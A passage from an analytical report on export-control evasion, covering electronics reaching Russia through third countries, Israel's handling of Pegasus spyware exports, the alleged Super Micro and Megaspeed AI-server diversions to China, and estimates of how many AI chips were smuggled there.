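Western sanctions on Russia since 2022 have produced far more data, because the goods are ordinary and traders declare most of them at some border. Reuters bought Russian customs records of individual shipments from the first months. The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* reports that at least $2.6 billion of computer components and electronics arrived through Hong Kong, Turkey and Estonia between April and October 2022. American companies such as Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments made at least $777 million of these goods. All three said that they were complying with the sanctions and had not shipped to Russia. That is compatible with the records, since traders can resell chips that the makers sold lawfully elsewhere.

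By the fourth quarter of 2022, Russia was importing 25 percent more chips and other dual-use goods than before the war. Re:Russia (2023) takes this figure from the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts, who found that Chinese and Hong Kong shell companies were the main suppliers.

Researchers' Russian customs data stop in April 2024, according to a presentation by Corisk, a risk consultancy, and SITE, a Stockholm research institute (2026). They now depend more on what other countries report, which gives a less direct view. Corisk and SITE take a country's imports from the West in 2019–2021 as a baseline and treat later trade as excessive if it is more than 20 percent higher. If a country bought $100 million of Western machinery a year before the war and $180 million in 2023, the method would flag the increase, but it could not establish whether traders sent the extra machines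 to Russia or local factories installed them.

Diversion is hardest to identify in trade data where the sums are largest. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that European and American exports to Kyrgyzstan rose almost sevenfold in 2022–2023 compared with the earlier trend, and those to Armenia rose 2.6 times. Economic growth in such small countries could not plausibly explain increases that large. But Turkey, the Emirates and Kazakhstan accounted for about $101 billion of the region's total increase of $133 billion. Their economies were also growing, and lawful demand could account for much of the increase. These figures also cover all goods, of which sensitive electronics are a small part.

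*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) used trade data for 2019–2024 and a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries mainly from their size and the distance between them. It found that direct EU exports of the embargoed goods to Russia fell sharply and immediately, so the embargo worked on the sellers it bound directly. *Chinese Export Gains, EU Export Losses, and Russian Import Reorientation* (Sjöholm, 2026) examined whether China's exports to Russia grew in the same product lines in which Europe's fell, and separately studied rerouting through Hong Kong, Turkey, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. A Chinese-made substitute for a European pump weakens the sanctions but is not diversion, so an end-use check on European pumps could not detect it.

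The methods of evasion are simple. Javorcik (2023) describes how a trader might declare a sanctioned industrial X-ray machine as a dental one, which is not sanctioned. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods move between them without customs controls. According to the Odessa Journal, importers in the two countries bring in Western chips as civilian products and then re-export them to Russia, which is legal under local rules. Researchers found seven traders based in Hong Kong or mainland China that had shipped military-use goods from more than 20 European electronics makers to Russia. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that some Russian-controlled traders avoided checks by selling Western products from factories in Asia or North Africa, so European customs officers never had a chance to examine them.

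Since 2025 Western governments have put more pressure on the middlemen. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* lists the main steps. In January 2025 Britain named 15 high-risk countries, including the Emirates, Turkey and Kazakhstan, and told exporters to take extra care with customers there. In October the EU sanctioned eight financial institutions in Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, the Emirates and Hong Kong for helping to circumvent sanctions.

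The trade seems to have shifted to other countries more than it shrank. According to a study described in the Odessa Journal, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan exported markedly more capacitors, transceivers and other items on the sanctions priority lists in 2025. In the most recent estimates, from June 2026, Corisk and SITE found "massive growth" in Emirati imports from the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the last quarter of 2025. Some of that growth may be lawful, since the Emirates were also building large data centers. None of these estimates can rule out that the traffic would have been even larger without the pressure.

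### Pegasus and the seller's off switch

Spyware is the closest precedent for exported AI models because, unlike with rockets and capacitors, the seller keeps some control after delivery. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets a government agency read the contents of a target's phone. It relies on flaws in phone software that Apple and Google repair when they find them, so customers need regular updates from NSO. The company also needed a license from Israel's Defense Ministry for each export. On paper, then, both NSO and the ministry had a say in whether a customer could keep using Pegasus.

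In July 2021 an international group of news organizations reported that Pegasus customers had hacked the phones of journalists and government officials, according to Ynet. Israel Hayom's *NSO scandal prompts Israel to limit cyber tech sales to 65 countries* (2021) adds human rights activists and Catholic clergy to the victims. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the surveillance was abusive, because investigators can find traces on an infected phone but cannot count the lawful uses of Pegasus, and NSO did not confirm who its customers were.

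In November 2021 the United States put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which restricted their access to American technology. That month it also emerged that Israel had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) reported that the new list consisted mainly of Western countries and left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico. All four had reportedly bought NSO's tools.

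In December the ministry rewrote the end-use certificate. According to Janes' *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports*, buyers had to agree to use the products only to prevent terrorism or investigate serious crimes, and the certificate stated that expressing criticism does not by itself count as terrorism. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reports that Israel warned it would shut down the systems of buyers who broke the terms.

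It is unclear whether the ministry had ever revoked a license. When reporters asked about the shorter list, it said that it took "appropriate steps" over violations but did not confirm any revocation. A seller with an off switch can use it to stop abuse only if it learns of the abuse. It could spot misuse by recording its customers' targets, but few foreign police or intelligence services would let a seller hold their secrets. Without those records, it must wait for someone else, such as a journalist, to find an infected phone. A company that serves an AI model over a network can at least read users' questions, but once it releases the weights, it cannot shut off other people's copies.

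By cutting the number of approved countries from 102 to 37, the ministry in effect admitted that it could not police use and would choose its buyers instead. A list of approved countries is much easier to enforce, but it excludes honest agencies in the other 65 and relies on the remaining 37 to behave.

Israel cannot stop the 65 countries it dropped from its cyber export list from buying elsewhere. The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* cites an Atlantic Council estimate that around 224 companies sold surveillance and hacking tools, only 27 of them based in Israel. Commercial pressure to export also remains. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announced single-stage licensing for most unclassified products and a much longer list of countries to which companies can market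 defense goods without a license. That reform concerns defense exports in general, so it may not have reopened the cyber list.

### Which controls held, and where pressure worked

Controls worked better for goods that an outsider can recognize and trace. The lot number on a rocket identified the buyer years after the sale, and some traffickers repacked ammunition or ground off factory marks to prevent such tracing. The Malaysian parts had no such history, and even nuclear experts could not say what they were for. AI servers have serial numbers, as rockets do, but they also have many lawful buyers, as capacitors do. A serial number will help an investigator who already has the server, but it won't help anyone spot a suspicious order.

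The sellers' knowledge and incentives varied. The chipmakers had publicly committed to the sanctions, but their products reached Russia through traders who had not. Scomi's staff accepted a cover story they had no reason to question, for an order that was small by the network's standards. NSO knew which agencies it had sold to and could have cut them off, but it depended on them for income. A technical link lets a seller cut off customers but does not change the seller's incentives.

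States caused the most serious failures. Some, such as Malaysia, had no law to enforce, and others, such as Kyrgyzstan, had a trade treaty that made the onward sale legal. The United States and Saudi Arabia, and allegedly the United Arab Emirates, passed on arms in breach of end-use commitments they had signed. End-use checks are aimed at companies that deceive their governments, and they do little to stop a government that has decided to supply someone else's war, especially when the exporting country needs that government as a customer or an ally.

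Pressure has still worked in some cases. Libya had spent years negotiating for sanctions relief and approached Britain in March 2003, well before the seizure at Taranto. The captured parts gave American and British officials proof they could show without exposing their informants, and Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, renounced the weapons program that December. Israel shortened its list the same month Washington restricted NSO, although reporting on abuses had been building since July. Italy revoked its licenses for missile and bomb exports to the Emirates in 2021, but that decision seems not to have lasted, since DAWN has been urging Rome to reinstate it.

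In all three cases the pressure fell on a single government that could stop the trade on its own. Libya and Israel also wanted something that the other side could withhold. The electronics trade with Russia has no equivalent target. A bank in Bishkek may close a trader's account, but the trader can register another company in Dubai or Hong Kong and place the same order.

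## How AI servers were diverted through Southeast Asia

Third-country companies that order goods for someone else also appear in the American prosecutions over AI chips. The best-known case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers, the rack-mounted computers that hold AI chips, often eight to a machine. In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court.

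### The alleged route to China

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the scheme prosecutors allege. Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers whose customers were in China, where US rules bar the sale of such servers without a license. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

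Until delivery, the transaction looked like an ordinary regional sale. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, because Super Micro would not have approved the orders for a Chinese customer.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of those assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Neither figure is an estimate of the total diverted, because the first includes all of Company-1's purchases and the second covers only a few weeks.

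### Why a count of boxes can fail

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that Company-1's orders were growing. They put holds on shipments and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

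The Justice Department says the defendants also staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. Some were in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million in shipments. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly put serial-number labels on some of the same replicas and packed them in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, but it is unclear from that description whether the replicas deceived the officers.

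A serial number label identifies a server only if it is on the right machine. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels confirms only that the declared number of labels is at the declared address. To confirm that the boxes contain the declared servers, the inspector would have to open a random sample and start the machines.

A data center in operation is much harder to fake. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need about 10 megawatts, and the operator has to buy that electricity from a supplier. A warehouse full of boxed AI servers is a reason for suspicion, since the machines earn nothing there and lose value as newer chips come out. But an honest buyer may be waiting for a building to be finished, and the alleged false leases would have supported that explanation.

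### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited by Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three charges that the Justice Department announced in March. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the judge is due to sentence Sun in September 2027.

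Sun has pleaded guilty, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the delay came after his lawyer told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, and that the company's response might produce documents important to the defense.

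Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the three men deceived it. According to Supermicro (2026), its independent directors finished an investigation in August 2026 and found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme, or that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties. The company also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

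These findings are compatible with the indictment. Liaw had left by then, so the statement about current managers does not cover him. The alleged sales also went through a buyer that was not known to be restricted. Fortune (2026) notes that an earlier board inquiry in 2024 found no evidence that the company was circumventing export controls. Company-1 was already buying servers that year.

### Megaspeed

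The facts are less clear in the case of Megaspeed, and prosecutors have not announced any charges against the company. Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a young company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. Alice Huang founded it in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia gave it partner status within four days, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

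Bloomberg had earlier found from customs records that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth about $4.6 billion. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The discrepancy is serious but does not prove diversion. Chips may be in storage or at a site that nobody counted, and the import records and site counts may refer to different dates. A full count by serial number, with the machines running, could settle much of the question.

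The Thai newspaper Thairath, summarizing Bloomberg, says that Megaspeed imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand and did not explain where the money came from. This is not proof of wrongdoing either, because a company can buy servers on credit or with its customers' money. But it does mean that somebody else paid, and knowing who could show whether Megaspeed was buying for itself.

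Ownership also matters because Megaspeed could have needed a license even for chips that never left Malaysia if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The company was formerly 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed's current ownership as opaque. The US government has been examining the ownership, but no agency has published a finding.

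According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

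By June 2025, however, most of the chips had been sold. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* says that Megaspeed made most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to start in Southeast Asia on that date, but BIS dropped it that month. The alleged Super Micro diversions, worth $510 million, date from the same weeks. Honest buyers also had a reason to order before the deadline, so a rush of orders would not have identified the dishonest ones.

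Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with the American inspections. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census may be useful, particularly if the firm publishes serial numbers and tests the machines. But Megaspeed is paying for it, and there has been well over a year to move any chips missing since 2025.

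Later that month, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to China, in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. Huang's link to the building does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed. By 3 December the United States had put the company's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist, and the operator DayOne Data Centers had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore are conducting their own inquiries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

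### The smaller prosecutions

The Justice Department said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The cases vary greatly in size. In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). In early October 2026, they charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

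A Texas case is further along and has produced a plea agreement. According to The Wire China's description of it, a man named Hsu, acting through a company called Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

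In these cases, as in the Super Micro allegations, the buyer appeared to be allowed to have the chips. The smugglers ordered from a reputable seller through a company in the United States or a permitted country and lied about who would use the goods. Lenovo had even less reason than an exporter to examine its customer's story, because a sale between two American addresses needs no export license.

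Smaller consignments are also common. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or less than $270,000 each on average, which suggests a server or two at a time. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, inside larger contracts and through little-known suppliers. Trade statistics point to much larger flows. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

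### What a smuggler can earn

Chinese buyers pay a significant premium for restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Hsu's deal with Lenovo works out at about $23,000 a chip. If Chinese buyers pay 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, the markup would be roughly $11,500 to $23,000 a chip, or $92,000 to $184,000 on an eight-chip server. On the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025, it would be $255 million to $510 million. Brokers, shippers and Company-1 would all have taken a share.

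The premium also determines how many shipments a smuggler can afford to lose. If officials seize a share *p* of the goods and the rest sell at *m* times the purchase price, the business covers its purchases as long as

(1 − *p*) × *m* > 1, which means *p* < 1 − 1/*m*.

Smugglers who resell goods at 1.5 times the price they paid can lose up to a third of them before losing money, and those who resell at twice the price can lose half. The cost of freight, bribes and replicas would lower these figures somewhat, but inspectors would still have to intercept a large share of the trade to make it unprofitable through seizures alone.

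Fines are a limited deterrent. BIS's civil penalties for fiscal 2025 totaled $108 million, less than half of the lower estimate of the markup on the spring 2025 shipments. The Justice and Commerce Departments say that penalties have risen eighteenfold since the previous administration, but the government cannot collect them from a front company that has already disappeared.

Prison is a stronger deterrent, because a share of the markup is unlikely to make up for a long sentence. In the Super Micro case, conspiracy to violate export control law carries up to 20 years, and each of the other two charges in the March indictment carries up to five. But this threat works mainly on people American police can arrest. Liaw lived in California and Sun was arrested there, while Chang was still a fugitive when the charges were announced. The indictment did not charge any of the buyers in China.

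Legal sales would reduce the premium more directly. Washington now allows vetted Chinese customers to buy the H200 with a 25 percent duty. If sellers pass on the whole duty, these customers have no reason to pay a smuggler more than 1.25 times the maker's price, and at that price a smuggler who lost more than a fifth of the goods would lose money. Buyers who fail the vetting, and anyone who wants newer chips, would still pay the full premium. Legal sales would also give China more computing power, which the controls were meant to prevent.

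### Who could have noticed

Nvidia knew more than anyone else about the market as a whole but little about individual users, because it sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies and often does not deal with the final buyer. It had grounds for concern by 2024, when it asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to a report cited in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion. It had a better chance to check Megaspeed, an official partner and its largest customer in the region, but it also had a lot of revenue to lose by asking hard questions.

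Super Micro's compliance staff checked closely enough to stop shipments. If the indictment is right, the weakness was that a co-founder responsible for business development could get the holds lifted. A compliance office that reports to the same executives as the sales team can object to a shipment but cannot enforce the objection. The company says its board has adopted all of the investigation's recommendations for strengthening its export compliance program.

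The logistics firm in the indictment had the most direct evidence, because it handled the servers, replaced marked boxes with unmarked ones and presumably knew where they were going next. But shippers repack goods for many lawful reasons, and they are paid whether or not the cargo has a license. Banks saw the payments, some of which went through New York, but banks mainly check that the parties are not under sanctions, and an invoice from a well-known American manufacturer would look reassuring. Asking how Company-1 or Megaspeed could afford its purchases might have revealed more than inspecting a warehouse.

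Data center operators can see what a tenant installs and how much electricity it uses, so an operator would soon know if a tenant with billions of dollars' worth of servers was using only a few racks. The operator would have little reason to tell anyone as long as the tenant paid the rent. DayOne dropped Speedmatrix only after the United States had blacklisted it. Host governments could require operators to report what tenants install and how much electricity they use, but these governments also compete to attract data centers.

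Of these parties, only the Commerce Department had a duty to investigate and no sales to lose. It suspected Megaspeed in 2024, a year before the company made most of its purchases, but American law did not require a license for many of the sales, so BIS could not block them by refusing one. The department could have put Megaspeed on its Entity List on suspicion, but that risked punishing the company if it was innocent and alerting it if it was guilty. Instead, the department gathered evidence while the orders went through.

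## How many chips were diverted

Prosecutors and journalists find only some of the diverted chips, so adding up their cases cannot give the total. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, gives several reasons why nobody has a direct count. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, which gives companies little reason to follow a chip past the first sale. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and it reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China. Researchers could trace Western electronics in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware, but nobody in China has a similar reason to hand over servers.

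Analysts therefore extrapolate from the known cases and from what sellers tell reporters. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It combines a model of how chips leave the lawful supply chain with a model of the Chinese market where dealers sell them.

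### From the alleged cases to a total

The diversion model begins with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for about 111,000, so two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the total. The compute exceeds the number of chips because many of them were B200s, a Blackwell model with roughly 2.5 times the compute of an H100. In the Super Micro case, for example, the analysts assume 80,000 chips, half of them B200s:

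40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000 H100-equivalents.

The evidence behind these counts varies. For Hao Global, the company in the Texas case, the list includes only the 1,776 chips that are believed to have reached China, according to the plea agreement, out of the 7,000 or more that the company agreed to buy. The Megaspeed figure of about 50,000 is the company's known imports minus the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia cataloged at its sites.

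Epoch AI then makes two corrections. It reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, keeping 80 percent in the middle case. It also divides by the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggling that has come to light:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × 0.80 ÷ detection rate.

Applying the first correction to the whole alleged total leaves about 226,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing that by detection rates of 80, 25 and 10 percent gives 282,000, 902,000 and 2.26 million.

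The middle estimate, 902,000, is well above the diversion model's median of about 530,000, mainly because the analysts also discount the largest cases one by one. They assume that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China, along with zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoint of each range cuts the alleged total from 282,000 to about 191,000. The table shows the effect.

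| Detection rate | All cases at full value, less 20% | Two largest cases at their midpoints, less 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |

The right-hand column comes close to the model's published 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its middle value is still somewhat high, probably in part because the analysts also discount the smaller cases individually.

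The table includes a 60 percent row because Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. The discrepancy affects the low end of the estimate but has little effect on the middle.

A bigger problem is that nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The analysts drew partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. The analysts expect a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That argument holds for a company with two years of invoices, but not for smugglers who have never been caught.

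Dividing everything by one detection rate also assumes the hidden schemes resemble the known ones. Large schemes may be easier to find. Suppose half of the compute in schemes as big as the top two is detected, but only a tenth in smaller ones. The two big cases, discounted as before, would then imply about 258,000 H100-equivalents and the other ten about 240,000. The total is close to the model's median, but nearly half of the smuggling would be in schemes that investigators mostly miss.

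The known total also grows as past diversions are discovered. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, notes that investigators reconstructed the recent cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. One of its examples is the $300 million California indictment of October 2026, which came after the April estimate and alleges that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user paperwork.

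### From the sellers in China to a total

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and some talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. The assumed number of vendors is 38 to 150 for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, a wider range because fewer reports that year gave a number. Each vendor is assumed to sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

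A rough estimate for 2024 uses the geometric midpoints of the ranges, about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. The analysts think about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and buyers arrange the rest themselves, so the total would be 120,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 146,000 chips. The true figure could be much higher if a few vendors are very large. The Financial Times reported that one vendor, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips between April and July 2025, and the model allows for much higher sales per vendor in those months.

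Vendor counts can overstate the number of chips, because a dealer can advertise chips it does not have and two dealers can list the same supplier's stock. Grunewald and Fist found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, whose stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but they called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined estimate comes from repeatedly drawing one value from each model and averaging the two, with more weight on the diversion model. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so averaging the draws raises the median. The combined median of 660,000 is therefore closer to the resale model's median than to the diversion model's, despite the weighting.

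Averaging also narrows the range. The top of the diversion model's range is about nine times the bottom, while the top of the combined range is less than six times the bottom. Some narrowing is fair because the models have different main unknowns, the detection rate in one and sales per vendor in the other. But the models share some evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and the dealers the Financial Times described may have been selling some of the Super Micro servers.

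By the same analysis, 300,000 H100-equivalents is about a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself, so that legal supply was roughly 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about 35 percent of the compute inside China at the median, 19 percent at the low end and 57 percent at the high end.

### The earlier estimates

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
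|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges in the table are 90 percent ranges. The medians for the two years do not add up to Epoch's total because medians of skewed distributions generally do not add.

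Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 diverted chips. They modeled two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and another in which real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and re-exporting a portion. The estimate is about 11 times the figure they used in October 2023, when they gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.

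*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips and adds a simulation for 2025. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100-equivalent, but Epoch AI converted the same estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents because about a third of the chips would have been older, slower A100s. The 2025 simulation first gave a median of 240,000. Zakaria raised its lower bound after the Super Micro charges, and the median rose to 312,000.

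The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because one supplied the starting point for another and the vendor range for the third, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. A single indictment changed the median of one estimate by 30 percent.

As another check, ChinaTalk compared two estimates of China's total compute. Zakaria added up legal imports, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented compute and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and got nearly the same number. The match gives some support to the total but cannot confirm the smuggled part, because rented compute is the largest and least certain item in the sum. If smuggling were half the estimated size, slightly more rented compute would make up the difference.

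### Trade and procurement records

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on dealers or indictments, because a lawful shipment should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's records. In September 2026, Juniewicz, who also wrote the April estimate, compared the two countries' records of servers sent from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion and Malaysia $0.6 billion, a gap of $3.2 billion.

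Smuggling would produce this pattern. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs, which has required permits for American AI chips since 2025, but the Chinese importer has broken no Chinese law and can declare the goods accurately. Two seizures show how the exports go missing. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June officers found 72 servers that the shipper had declared as computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October they stopped servers declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for another Asian destination, which the reports do not name.

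Lawful trade can also produce such a gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they understand the goods to be going. China can therefore record a server assembled in Johor and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. The effect may be large because Malaysia has a real server industry. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles servers there. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports at all. Import values also include freight and insurance, but this would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

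The goods are also hard to identify. Tom's Hardware notes that the customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Chips shipped as loose cards fall under a different heading, so a comparison of server trade would miss them.

Even if smuggling explained the whole gap, the number of chips would be well below the April median. The Super Micro figures imply about $31,000 a chip. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 102,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents if the mix of models were the same. If the importers declared black-market prices 1.5 to 2 times as high, the total would fall to between 90,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents. Adding this estimate to the 282,000 could count some chips twice, since Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia. The estimate also leaves out chips diverted through other countries.

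The records that name individual chips cover far less. At the same price, the $13.4 million of shipments that C4ADS traced would contain roughly 430 chips. Together with the 56 chips in university contracts, they equal about a tenth of a percent of the 466,000 chips in Epoch's median. C4ADS is almost certain that its findings understate the trade. It counted only chips named in documents, and the contracts came from a period of about half a year. These records establish that particular routes and buyers exist, but they cannot establish the total volume.

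Much larger collections of Chinese purchasing documents have the same limitation. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and identified 374 companies that helped supply Nvidia chips. Some records concern the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023, so those chips may have come from stock sold legally before then.

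Other evidence is even harder to convert into a number of chips. In November 2026, researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A developer could have trained those models in a rented data center abroad without smuggling anything. Some of the chips that reach China may also leave again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that offer to ship restricted chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. These offers don't prove that any chips were shipped, but the April estimate counts chips that arrived in China and does not subtract any that were sent elsewhere.

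### How policy moves the volume

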